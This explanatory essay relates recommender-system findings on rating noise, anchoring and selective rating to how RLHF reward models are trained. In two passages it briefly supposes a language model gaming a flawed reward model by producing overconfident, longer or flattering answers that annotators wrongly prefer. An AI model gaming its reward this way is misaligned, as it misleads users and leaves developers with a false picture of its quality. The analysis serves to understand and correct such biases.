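# What recommender-system research on implicit and explicit feedback teaches about preference learning

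## What do recommenders and reward models learn from?

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items from a large collection of films, songs, products or posts to show a particular person. It predicts what the person will like from their own and other people's ratings, purchases, clicks and viewing time. A reward model does a related job in the training of chatbots. It is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a number estimating how good people would find the answer. Developers then train a language model to write answers that get high numbers. Reward models learn mostly from people's choices between two answers, but they can also learn from thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, emoji reactions and records of which answers users copied.

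Recommender-system researchers have studied this kind of evidence for more than two decades, and much of what they found is about how it misleads. Whether their findings hold for reward models depends on how closely the two settings match. The mathematics is similar, but the data are only sometimes produced in similar ways, and developers use the resulting predictions rather differently.

### Kinds of feedback

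Explicit feedback is a judgement that a person gives on purpose, such as rating a film four stars out of five or choosing between two chatbot answers shown side by side. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a developer reads as evidence of preference, such as watching a film to the end or copying a chatbot's answer into an email. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), explicit feedback is easier to learn from, while implicit feedback, a side effect of things people do for other reasons, is often much easier to get.

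Volunteered feedback is explicit feedback that users give without being asked, such as pressing the thumbs-up on a film's page or under a chatbot's answer. It is self-selected, because users decide which films or answers to judge. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which only a small percentage of users gave explicit feedback, and those who did tended to be more expressive. Star ratings are often volunteered too, which matters a good deal for the films that people leave unrated.

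In practice, implicit and explicit feedback overlap. Li and colleagues interviewed 34 active users of Chinese social media platforms and found that many deliberately skipped or clicked posts to steer what the algorithm would show next. Such a skip is closer to an instruction than to a spontaneous reaction, but both look the same in the log. Researchers also disagree about labels. Li and colleagues count a "like" as implicit feedback, as does *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). But a like is a deliberate judgement, and it has more in common with a thumbs-up than with a click.

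### From predicting stars to predicting behaviour

The classic recommender problem starts from a table with one row for each user and one column for each item. Each cell holds the user's rating of the item, and most cells are empty. In 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by mail, released such a table for a public contest. It contained more than 100 million ratings, on a scale of one to five stars, from about 500,000 customers on more than 17,000 films. These ratings filled just over 1 percent of the cells. Contestants had to predict some 3 million ratings that Netflix had held back, and the first team to beat the company's own system by 10 percent would win a million dollars.

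The method that came to dominate the contest was matrix factorisation. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, explain it from the position of the leading team. The system describes each item $i$ by a short list of numbers, the vector $q_i$, and each user $u$ by a list of the same length, $p_u$. The predicted rating is the product of the two:

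$$\hat r_{ui} = q_i^\top p_u$$

Suppose each list has only two numbers. For a film, the first measures how far it is aimed at men (positive) or women (negative), and the second how serious (positive) or escapist (negative) it is. Koren and colleagues place an imaginary viewer, Gus, on these axes. The numbers here are made up to show the arithmetic. Let Gus be $(1, -1)$, meaning he likes films aimed at men and dislikes serious ones. If *Dumb and Dumber* is at $(0.6, -0.9)$, the product is $0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5$, so his predicted rating is 1.5 stars above the film's average. For *The Color Purple*, at $(-0.7, 0.8)$, it is 1.5 stars below the film's average. *Braveheart*, at $(0.8, 0.8)$, is aimed at men but serious, so the two effects cancel to zero.

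Nobody supplies the axes by hand. The system finds both sets of vectors by making the squared error as small as possible over the known ratings:

$$\min_{q,\,p} \sum_{(u,i)\in K} \left(r_{ui} - q_i^\top p_u\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert q_i\rVert^2 + \lVert p_u\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $K$ is the set of filled cells, and the term with $\lambda$ penalises large numbers to keep the system from fitting a few ratings too closely. The sum leaves out the empty cells, which is harmless only if people leave them empty for reasons unrelated to the ratings they would have given.

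Much of the variation in ratings arises because some people are harsh and some films are widely liked, not because a particular film suits a particular person. Koren and colleagues therefore start with the sum of an overall average, an offset for the item and an offset for the user. If the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* usually gets half a star more than average, and Joe usually gives 0.3 stars less, then the starting estimate for Joe and *Titanic* is 3.9, before accounting for his particular tastes.

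The contest scored entries by root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Netflix's own system had an error of 0.9514 stars, and winning the prize required reducing it to 0.8563, a 10 percent improvement. By 2008 Koren, Bell and Volinsky, working with another team, had achieved a 9.46 percent improvement.

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), both then at Netflix, write in *The Netflix Recommender System* that star prediction suited the DVD business partly because a rating was the company's main sign that a customer had watched the disc. With streaming, Netflix could record what each member watched, on which device, at what time of day and how intensively, and which recommendations it had shown that the member did not play. They conclude that there are much better ways to help people find something to watch than ranking by predicted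 stars.

In 2017 Netflix replaced the stars on its streaming service with thumbs. Its head of product, Todd Yellin, told reporters, according to Variety, that members would give documentaries five stars and silly films three, but then watch the silly films more often. In tests, thumbs brought in three times as many ratings as stars. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* says this was because many members thought of stars as a public review, as on a shopping site, but understood thumbs as a way to teach the system their tastes. So the form of the question changed how many people answered it, and may also have changed who answered.

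YouTube made a similar change while still relying only on behaviour. *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) likens YouTube's earlier reliance on clicks to recommending a television show by how many people flipped past the channel. The company switched to watch time, and views immediately fell by 20 percent, according to a later YouTube account of the system. That account also describes a further move to satisfaction surveys. Clicks and watch time both measure engagement, which is how much a person uses or reacts to a system, whatever they think of it on reflection.

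Behaviour has since become the usual training data for large recommenders. *MTRec* (2025), a paper on inferring what users really value, attributes this to explicit feedback being very sparse. Behavioural data is plentiful but ambiguous. Hu, Koren and Volinsky had already pointed out in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* that records of behaviour contain little evidence of what people dislike.

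### How a reward model is fitted and used

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brought preference learning into chatbots. Its premise is that people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one or write down a formula for one. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a pipeline that runs roughly as follows.

1. Developers take a language model that can already follow instructions, give it a prompt, and sample two or more responses.
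2. A person reads the responses and picks the better one. Some labs ask how much better, on a scale of up to eight points, but commonly reduce the answer to a plain win or loss before training.
3. Developers fit a reward model to a large collection of these choices.
4. They train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

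The third step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one option beats another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ for the response that the person chose and $y_l$ for the one that lost. Then

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

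and training minimises the average, over all recorded comparisons, of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

When two responses have equal scores, the model gives each an even chance of winning, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores one point higher, its predicted chance of winning is 73 percent and the loss falls to 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the chance is 27 percent and the loss rises to 1.31. Training on each comparison therefore raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's, and the push is strongest when the rejected response scored furthest above the chosen one.

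This formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding five points to the score of every response to a given prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero and a high score does not mean "good" in the way that five stars might. As Lambert notes, the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative shown. Joe's habit of rating everything 0.3 stars low would cancel out if he compared two films, since the same offset applies to both. Kaufmann and colleagues list less bias and inconsistency among the advantages of comparisons over ratings. One disadvantage they list is that each comparison contains little information, which makes it easier for a reward model to credit the wrong feature of a response.

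Matrix factorisation has a vector for each user, but the standard reward model has none for the person who judged. It therefore learns one scale of quality from everyone's pooled choices, and where people disagree, its scores fall somewhere in between.

The fourth step treats the language model as a policy, the general term for whatever chooses what people see. Writing $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_0$ for the starting model, developers look for the $\pi$ that maximises

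$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The first part is the average score of the model's responses. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the model puts its probability on responses that the starting model would seldom have produced, and the constant $\beta$ weights this penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement. It was trained on comparisons between responses of a certain kind, and its scores are unreliable for responses very different from those.

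### Human preference data in 2026

Post-training is the work done on a language model after it has learned to predict text. When ChatGPT made RLHF famous, RLHF was most of what people meant by post-training, but in the February 2026 edition of his book, Lambert calls it "just one piece". Two other pieces are fine-tuning on example answers, which teaches a model the format of a conversation, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a maths answer is right or whether code runs. Verifiable rewards don't require a model of anyone's preferences, but they only cover tasks with checkable answers, so tone, helpfulness and judgement still depend on preference data.

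Even there, people no longer supply all the preferences. Another language model can make the comparison (AI feedback) or grade a response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Lambert reports that many teams new to the work skip human data entirely because it is slow and expensive to collect, with half a million dollars counting as a small contract. Professional workforces still produce preference datasets for the most popular models. Nobody outside the labs knows what share of the preference data behind the newest models comes from humans.

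So a finding about human feedback applies to only part of post-training. That part is probably larger than the number of human labels suggests, since people write the rubrics and developers often check AI judges against human choices. Products also collect users' reactions. ChatGPT has shown users two answers and asked which they prefer, and image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures at once and train on the user's pick. Companies train on such reactions in some applications and only use them to compare models in others. The use of copying and other implicit feedback is at an earlier stage, at least in published research. Wang and colleagues propose a way to train reward models on it, but they test the method on copying simulated from existing explicit labels.

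### Where the two settings match and where they differ

Most parts of a recommender have a counterpart in RLHF.

| Recommender system | RLHF |
|---|---|
| User | Annotator, or user of the chatbot |
| Item, such as a film | Response |
| Search query or viewing session | Prompt |
| Exposure: the user was shown the item | Sampling: the model wrote the response and someone saw it |
| Click, play or rating | Reaction: a choice, a thumb, a copied answer |
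| Predicted rating or predicted click | Reward model's score |
| Ranking rule | Language model |

The exposure row is the easiest to overlook. People can react only to films that appeared on their screen or responses that the model wrote, and in both settings the system being trained determines what appears. The two settings are less alike in other ways, and three differences affect which recommender findings can carry over.

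Paid annotators who compare two responses see both options, whereas a recommender's users may notice only a few of the titles on offer. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe a Netflix homepage with about 40 rows of up to 75 titles. A typical member lost interest after 60 to 90 seconds, having looked at 10 to 20 titles, perhaps three of them in detail. From a log of plays alone, an analyst cannot tell which of the other titles the member rejected and which they never noticed. An annotator is expected to read both responses, so the one they don't choose has been compared with the one they do. The developer also decides which pairs are judged, whereas a film service has to rely on the ratings its members choose to give. But Netflix members choose what they themselves will watch. Annotators follow long instructions, often judge answers to other people's questions, and never have to live with the advice.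 Thumbs ratings and copied answers from a chatbot's users resemble a recommender's data in many ways, because these users have needs of their own and don't react to most of what they see.

A language model also generates its items instead of choosing them from a catalogue. Films in the Netflix contest had close to 6,000 ratings each on average, enough to learn a separate vector for most of them. A chatbot's response may get one judgement and never occur again in the same words. In recommender terms, every response is a new item, and methods based purely on other people's ratings fail on new items. Koren and colleagues call this the cold start problem and note that methods based on an item's content handle it better. A reward model is a content-based method that infers quality from features of the text, so if annotators preferred longer answers, it can learn to favour length. The items also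 change during training. Lambert explains that preference data work best when they come from the current family of models, and developers may collect new comparisons repeatedly, as Meta did in 14 stages for Llama 2.

The most consequential difference may be how hard developers optimise against the learned score. A recommender that overrates a certain kind of film will show that kind too often, but it can only pick from films that exist. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model over many rounds toward whatever the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates confident-sounding answers, the policy can learn to produce answers more confident than any that an annotator ever saw. The penalty for drifting from the starting model slows this down but doesn't correct the score. The same problem develops more slowly in recommenders, because it depends on the people who make the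 items responding to incentives, whereas in RLHF the model adapts within a training run. While YouTube ranked videos by views, thousands of creators learned which thumbnails attracted clicks, and YouTube gave that as a reason for changing the measure in 2012.

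## How reliable are the ratings people give on purpose?

People often give a different rating when asked again about the same film, though recommender researchers long treated a star rating as the truth about a person's taste. When developers optimise hard for a score learned from judgements like these, they also optimise for any mistakes in them.

### Asking the same person twice

*Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use* (Hill, Stead and colleagues, 1995) describes an early film recommender that ran by email and used ratings from one to ten. Six weeks after people first sent in ratings, the researchers asked 100 of them to rate the same list again, and 22 replied. Three of the new lists matched the old ones perfectly and were evidently copies, so the researchers dropped them. For the other 19 people, the first and second ratings correlated at 0.83.

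That figure puts a ceiling on prediction. Suppose each rating is a settled opinion $t$ plus a random error $e$, and the errors on the two occasions are unrelated. The correlation between the two sets of ratings is then the share of the variation that comes from opinion:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(t)}{\mathrm{Var}(t) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

If a system knew everyone's settled opinion, its predictions would correlate with people's ratings at $\sqrt{\rho}$, because only the ratings would contain error. With $\rho = 0.83$, that correlation is 0.91. Hill and colleagues' best method reached 0.62, and the ratings of two nationally known critics reached 0.22, so noise in people's ratings was not yet the main obstacle.

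Nineteen volunteers are too few to establish a ceiling with much confidence, and some may have remembered their earlier answers. The correlation would also be 1 if someone rated every film exactly one point lower the second time, so counting exact repeats is a stricter test. *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017) describes an experiment in which people rated film trailers several times. Only 35 percent gave the same rating each time, about half used two different ratings, and 15 percent used three or more. The paper shows that such inconsistency can reverse a comparison between two recommenders, so that the one with the lower error on the first set of ratings has the higher error when the same people rate again.

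### The magic barrier

Recommender researchers call the point at which noise stops further improvement the magic barrier, a term that Bellogín, Said and de Vries, in *The Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, trace to a 2004 paper by Herlocker and colleagues. Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, derive it for root-mean-square error, the measure that Netflix used in its contest. They write user $u$'s rating of item $i$ as

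$$r_{ui} = \mu_{ui} + \varepsilon_{ui}$$

where $\mu_{ui}$ is the average rating the person would give if asked many times, and $\varepsilon_{ui}$ is the error on this occasion. The best possible system predicts $\mu_{ui}$ every time. It still has an error of

$$B = \sqrt{\text{average of } \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_{ui})}$$

taken over the pairs of users and items that occur. Said and Bellogín regard any improvement below an estimated barrier as meaningless, since it probably comes from fitting the noise.

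To estimate $B$, researchers need repeated ratings. A study on Moviepilot, a commercial film recommender, collected 6,299 second ratings of films from 306 users. With only two ratings per person for each film, the estimate depends heavily on the formula. If someone gives a film four stars and later three, Bellogín and colleagues count the full one-star difference as noise. Said and Bellogín's later procedure uses each rating's distance from the average of the two, which is half a star. The standard estimate of the error in a single rating is the difference divided by $\sqrt 2$, or 0.71 stars. The one-star figure is too high because it includes the errors in both ratings, and the half-star figure is too low because the average of two ratings is usually closer to them than the person's long-run average is.

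When people re-rate films on a five-star scale, the root-mean-square difference between their two sets of ratings ranges from about 0.56 to 0.82. Dividing by $\sqrt 2$ to estimate the noise in a single rating puts the lowest error a predictor could achieve between 0.39 and 0.58. The Netflix Prize required an error of 0.8563, which suggests that contestants still had plenty of room to improve. Using 0.82 as the limit would wrongly imply that they had almost none. Netflix's customers may, however, have rated less consistently than the people in re-rating experiments.

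Some people's ratings are also noisier than others'. Bellogín and colleagues tried to identify these people without asking anyone to rate twice, by measuring how much each user's ratings vary within each genre. They split users of MovieLens, a film site run by the University of Minnesota, in half on this measure and trained a recommender on everyone. Its error was 0.974 stars for the half whose ratings varied less and 1.195 for the other half. When they trained only on the half that varied less, the error for that half fell to 0.933, even with less data.

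Coherence may not identify careless raters, since a person who gives everything three stars would look perfectly coherent and be very easy to predict. The Moviepilot results support this suspicion, because the spread of a user's ratings ignoring genre tracked their measured noise about as well as the spread within genres. A developer who dropped "incoherent" raters might mainly be dropping people who use the whole scale.

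### Ratings that follow the prediction

Random errors have no consistent direction, but a recommender can push ratings one way by showing its prediction. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues tested this on MovieLens in 2003. In one experiment, users re-rated films while looking at a "prediction" that the researchers had sometimes set one point above or below their earlier rating. The new ratings tended to move in the same direction. According to Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*, some users switched from a negative rating to a positive one or the reverse. Users rating films for the first time also leaned towards the displayed number, whether or not the researchers had skewed it. However, users were less satisfied with the system when its predictions were wrong.

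Those users were rating films from memory, which may have made them easier to sway. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, therefore had people rate something they had just watched. In the first of three experiments, 206 people saw the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Most also saw a rating that a recommender had supposedly predicted for them, which was really a fixed 1.5 or 4.5 stars. Viewers who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 stars on average. The others gave these averages:

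| What viewers saw | Prediction of 1.5 | Prediction of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before watching | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| Prediction after watching | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| "Tentative" prediction from a system in early development, before watching | 2.83 | 3.08 |

The number shifted ratings about as much when people saw it after the episode, so it probably affected how they rated the episode and not how much they enjoyed it. Describing the system as unfinished shrank the gap in ratings to a quarter of a star, which was no longer statistically significant, but groups of about 30 are too small to show that the effect had disappeared.

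The third experiment measured the effect of predictions on ratings more finely. Sixty-one people each rated 40 jokes while seeing a real recommender's predictions, most of which the researchers had shifted up or down by as much as 1.5 stars. For each star of shift, ratings moved an average of 0.35 stars in the same direction. The effect varied widely between people, and a few people's ratings moved slightly in the opposite direction. The journal version, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), describes the relationship as continuous and linear, so even small prediction errors affect the ratings.

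A system that shows its predictions will therefore look more accurate than it is. If it overrates a joke by one star and the user's rating moves up by 0.35, the recorded error is 0.65. Changing the display helps somewhat. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, graphical ratings caused less bias than numerical ones, but no design removed the bias. It is safer to collect the rating before showing the prediction.

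### Different scales, and what comparisons fix

People also use rating scales differently. Some use every point, while others rate only the things they like and so use only the top. Matrix factorisation already has an offset for each user's harshness. A common further step is to divide by the person's spread:

$$z_{ui} = \frac{r_{ui} - \bar r_u}{s_u}$$

Here $\bar r_u$ is the user's average rating and $s_u$ is the standard deviation of their ratings. Suppose Ana averages three stars with a standard deviation of one, and Ben averages four with a standard deviation of half a star. Ana's four and Ben's four and a half both give $z = 1$. The weak point of this correction is the average. Ben's may be high only because he chooses films well, and subtracting it would then mark down his favourites as if he were a lenient rater.

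Pairwise comparison removes the effect of both a constant offset like Joe's and differences in spread. As long as a person's ratings rise with their opinion, the answer they like better still gets the higher rating.

Comparisons don't remove noise, however. When two answers are nearly as good as each other, the choice is close to a coin toss. Lambert describes ChatGPT once showing him two responses with almost the same content and asking which he preferred. Arena, a public site where people compare models, lets them declare a tie, but some annotation scales have an even number of points and so force a choice. The Bradley–Terry model fits noisier choices with a smaller gap between scores. For the same pair of answers, the fitted gap is 2.9 points if annotators pick the better one 95 percent of the time, but 1.1 points if they pick it 75 percent of the time.

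People can also be swayed by suggestion when they compare options. The rating experiments give good reason to expect that if an annotation tool shows people another model's verdict before they decide, their choices will drift towards it. The developer would then overestimate how well that model matches human judgement.

The form of the question can change which answer wins. For *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover collected both scores and direct choices for the same pairs of responses. The preference implied by the scores disagreed with the direct choice about 60 percent of the time, for human and AI annotators alike. People tended to score dense answers higher but to favour accuracy when comparing two answers. This makes the common practice of inferring choices from scores look risky. Lambert describes how users of datasets such as UltraFeedback pair the highest-scoring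 response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one and treat the result as a comparison. No one compared the two responses directly, and someone who did might have preferred the lower-scoring one.

### How often annotators agree

RLHF research usually measures reliability by how often different annotators choose the same answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., OpenAI, 2022) reported that the annotators who produced its training data agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, and that a second group, who produced none of it, agreed 77.3 percent of the time. There is little sign that agreement has risen much since. For its GDPval evaluation in 2025, OpenAI had experienced professionals compare work from their own occupations, and they agreed about 71 percent of the time, though the material was harder.

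These figures mix noise with differences in taste. If one annotator prefers a brief answer and another a thorough one, they may disagree every time even though each is consistent. Hill and colleagues avoided this by asking the same people twice.

Leave taste aside for a moment and suppose that one answer in each pair really is better. An annotator picks it 75 percent of the time, and different annotators' errors are independent. A perfect reward model always picks the better answer, so it agrees with a single annotator's labels 75 percent of the time and no more. A developer testing it on those labels would record a 25 percent error rate for a model that makes no errors. Two annotators would agree with each other even less often, since they must both be right or both be wrong:

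$$0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$$

If the developer collects three labels for each pair and takes the majority, the result is right whenever at least two annotators are right:

$$0.75^3 + 3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25 \approx 0.844$$

The highest score a perfect model could get rises to 84.4 percent. The same reasoning can be used to estimate annotators' accuracy from how often they agree. If errors are independent, the 72.6 percent agreement that Ouyang and colleagues reported implies that annotators are right about 84 percent of the time.

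Averaging removes random noise, and a developer can benefit from this in training without labeling every pair three times. Errors in opposite directions tend to cancel across many similar comparisons, so a reward model fitted to enough single labels can still rank the answers correctly. But this depends on the errors being independent.

### Errors that annotators share

Ratings people give on purpose are often unreliable. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write more and less assertive answers, then asked annotators to mark the errors. Annotators were less likely to spot factual errors in the assertive answers. Adding more annotators of the same kind would not have helped much, because the confident tone misled them in the same direction.

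The length of a response may also bias people's ratings. Arena's operators reported in 2024 that length influenced users' votes more than any other style feature they examined. Lambert adds that formatting, flattery and a response's opening words can also influence the choice too much. He considers length and formatting easier to detect and correct than flattery.

Averaging more labels can reinforce errors that annotators share. Suppose that in 70 percent of pairs nothing misleads the annotators, and each is right 90 percent of the time. In the other 30 percent, the worse answer is longer and more confident, and each annotator is right only 40 percent of the time. Each annotator's overall accuracy is 75 percent. If they judge each pair independently, taking the majority of more labels makes the result more accurate on the first group of pairs and less accurate on the second.

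| Labels per pair | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 84.4% | 78.6% |
| 5 | 89.6% | 78.9% |
| 9 | 95.1% | 77.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 70.0% |

When annotators share a bias toward longer answers, a few extra labels per pair improve accuracy slightly by removing random errors from the ordinary pairs, but adding more labels then reduces it. With enough annotators, the majority picks the longer answer in every pair where that answer is worse, and the majority label becomes less accurate than a single annotator's label.

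The problem would not show up in agreement rates. Two of the biased annotators in this example agree 73 percent of the time, almost exactly the rate Ouyang and colleagues found. Annotators who are right 84 percent of the time and make independent mistakes would agree just as often.

Testing the reward model on more labels from the same people wouldn't reveal their bias either. A perfect model agrees with their single labels 75 percent of the time, while a model that has learned their bias, and so picks the longer answer in every misleading pair, agrees 81 percent. A developer using this test would pick the biased model and use it to train a language model to write long, confident answers.

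Correcting the bias takes information about its cause. One approach adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model for the difference in length, $\Delta\ell$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \gamma\,\Delta\ell\big)$$

The developer fits $\gamma$ along with the scores and then ranks the answers on $r$ alone, much as a recommender removes a harsh user's offset. Arena similarly adjusts its rankings for style. But some long answers win because they contain more useful material, and the developer can't tell from the votes alone how much of length's effect is bias. That takes other evidence, such as a specialist's check of the facts or versions of the same answer padded to different lengths.

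### Which recommender habits RLHF has adopted

Recommender researchers have used repeated ratings to reduce noise as well as measure it. Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) asked users to re-rate items and used the second ratings to remove noise from the first, which improved accuracy significantly. Since re-rating everything is impractical, they also studied the gains from repeating only some ratings. RLHF developers sometimes collect labels from several people for the same pair, but published work rarely reports asking an annotator to label a pair again weeks later. Without those repeated labels, we can't separate noise from differences in taste in the 27 percent disagreement in Ouyang and colleagues' data.

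Lambert describes a form of quality control in which the first weeks of a typical six-week contract serve partly for calibration, and developers expect to throw away more of the early batches than of the later ones. Calibration can remove confusion about the instructions, but it can also make shared errors more uniform if the instructions reward the wrong thing.

Reward models seldom have terms for individual raters, even though some annotators are more reliable than others. A developer could give annotator $k$ a reliability $a_k$ and fit

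$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(a_k\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

so that choices from an inconsistent annotator count for less. This has a risk of its own, because the model judges reliability largely by agreement with everyone else. In the example above, an annotator who always ignored length would look less reliable than one who always fell for it.

Measured noise limits are even rarer. Developers often publish agreement rates, but seldom use them to estimate the highest test score a reward model could reach.

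## What happens when people rate only some of what they see?

Asking people to rate the same films twice measures the noise in their ratings, but it can't show what they think of the films they left unrated. The missing ratings matter because the recorded ones are rarely a fair sample of people's opinions. People mostly watch what they expect to enjoy, and they rate only some of what they watch.

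### Three kinds of missing data

The harm missing ratings do depends on why they are missing. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2007) applies a standard statistical classification of missing data to recommenders. In what follows, $X$ is the complete table of ratings, including those nobody gave, and $R$ is a table of the same shape that records which ratings people gave.

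Ratings are missing completely at random if the gaps don't depend on the ratings, so that $P(R \mid X) = P(R)$. A server fault that deleted a random tenth of all ratings would leave gaps like this.

Ratings are missing at random if the gaps depend only on recorded ratings, so that $P(R \mid X) = P(R \mid X_{\text{obs}})$. Despite the name, such gaps can follow a strict rule. Suppose a site stops asking people for ratings once they have given three films one star. Harsh raters then have more gaps, but the record shows who they are and why their ratings stop.

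Ratings are missing not at random (MNAR) if the chance that a rating is missing depends on its value. For example, someone may not bother to rate a song they found dull. In the data, that song looks the same as one they would have loved but never heard.

A developer fitting a model with parameters $\theta$ has to allow for every value the missing ratings might have had. Let $\mu$ describe how people decide what to rate. If ratings are missing at random, the probability of the gaps doesn't depend on the missing values, so it comes out of the integral:

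$$\int P(X \mid \theta)\,P(R \mid X_{\text{obs}}, \mu)\,dX_{\text{mis}} = P(R \mid X_{\text{obs}}, \mu)\,P(X_{\text{obs}} \mid \theta)$$

The first factor on the right doesn't contain $\theta$, so the developer can ignore it and fit the model to the filled cells. With MNAR data, ignoring it is no longer valid, and a model fitted this way, such as standard matrix factorisation, learns from a distorted sample.

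### Ratings of randomly chosen songs

To measure how distorted the sample is, researchers need people to rate things they didn't choose. Marlin and colleagues ran such a study in 2006 on LaunchCast, a Yahoo! Music radio service that let listeners rate songs from one to five stars and used the ratings to adjust their stations. Each listener rated ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, with a 30-second clip of each as a reminder. 35,786 listeners contributed data, and most of the analysis covers the 5,400 who had already rated at least ten of the songs in the study.

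Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for these random songs than for songs the same people had chosen to rate. The survey doesn't seem to have made people rate more harshly. About 1,700 of its ratings were for songs the listener had also rated in ordinary use, and the two sets of ratings agreed well.

When asked, 64.85 percent of listeners said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. They also estimated how often they rated songs at each of five levels of opinion, including love, hate and neutral. Their answers seem inconsistent with the rating propensities that Marlin and colleagues estimated from the data. The table matches the five opinions to the five star levels.

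| Opinion of the song | Listeners who said they rate such songs "very often" | Estimated chance that a rating is on record |
|---|---|---|
| Hate (1 star) | 77.6% | 1.4% |
| Don't like (2 stars) | 64.2% | 1.1% |
| Neutral (3 stars) | 36.5% | 2.7% |
| Like (4 stars) | 72.6% | 6.3% |
| Love (5 stars) | 93.9% | 22.5% |

Most listeners said they very often rate songs they hate, yet a song they would give one star was about sixteen times less likely to have a rating than a song they would give five. This is probably because the survey asked about songs people hear, and a station that has learned someone's taste seldom plays songs they hate. A rating's propensity is the chance that a person encounters the item multiplied by the chance that they then rate it, and differences in the first probably explain most of the gap here.

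### Inverse propensity scoring

A developer who knows how likely each rating was to be recorded can correct for selective rating with inverse propensity scoring (IPS), which weights each recorded rating by one over that probability, or propensity. The method comes from survey sampling and medical statistics, and *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) brought it to matrix factorisation.

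Suppose the table has $N$ cells. Let $\delta_{ui}$ be the quantity to average over all of them, such as the rating itself or the squared error of a prediction. Let $O_{ui}$ be 1 if user $u$'s rating of item $i$ is on record and 0 if it isn't, and let $p_{ui}$ be its propensity. The IPS estimate is

$$\hat R_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,i} \frac{O_{ui}\,\delta_{ui}}{p_{ui}}$$

Only the filled cells contribute, since $O_{ui}$ is zero elsewhere. The proof that the estimate is right on average takes three lines:

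$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R_{\text{IPS}}\big] &= \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,i} \frac{\mathbb{E}[O_{ui}]\,\delta_{ui}}{p_{ui}} \\
&= \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,i} \frac{p_{ui}\,\delta_{ui}}{p_{ui}} \\
&= \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,i} \delta_{ui}
\end{aligned}$$

The last line is the true average over the whole table.

Suppose a listener would give 200 songs five stars and 800 songs one star, for a true average of 1.8, but rates songs they like with probability 0.10 and songs they dislike with probability 0.01.

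| | Liked songs | Disliked songs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of songs | 200 | 800 |
| Rating | 5 | 1 |
| Propensity | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Ratings expected on record | 20 | 8 |
| IPS weight | 10 | 100 |

The plain average of the 28 recorded ratings is $(20 \times 5 + 8 \times 1)/28 = 3.86$, more than two stars too high. With IPS, each recorded rating of a liked song stands for ten songs and each rating of a disliked song for a hundred:

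$$\frac{20 \times 5 \times 10 + 8 \times 1 \times 100}{1000} = 1.8$$

To train a recommender this way, a developer divides each squared error in the matrix factorisation formula by its propensity and otherwise proceeds as before.

### What can go wrong with the weights

IPS needs accurate propensities. If the developer believes that the listener rates disliked songs with probability 0.02 when the true probability is 0.01, each of those eight ratings gets a weight of 50 and the estimate drops to 1.4. Schnabel and colleagues show that, in general, an estimate that uses propensities $\hat p_{ui}$ falls short of the truth by the average of $\delta_{ui}\,(1 - p_{ui}/\hat p_{ui})$.

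Even with the right propensities, the estimate is noisy. The listener will not rate exactly eight disliked songs every time, and each song above or below eight changes the estimate by a tenth of a star. The standard deviation of the IPS estimate in this example is about 0.35 stars. Rare observations with large weights dominate the result, so an estimate from thousands of ratings can be as noisy as one from far fewer.

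One remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of cells:

$$\hat R_{\text{SNIPS}} = \frac{\sum_{u,i} O_{ui}\,\delta_{ui}/p_{ui}}{\sum_{u,i} O_{ui}/p_{ui}}$$

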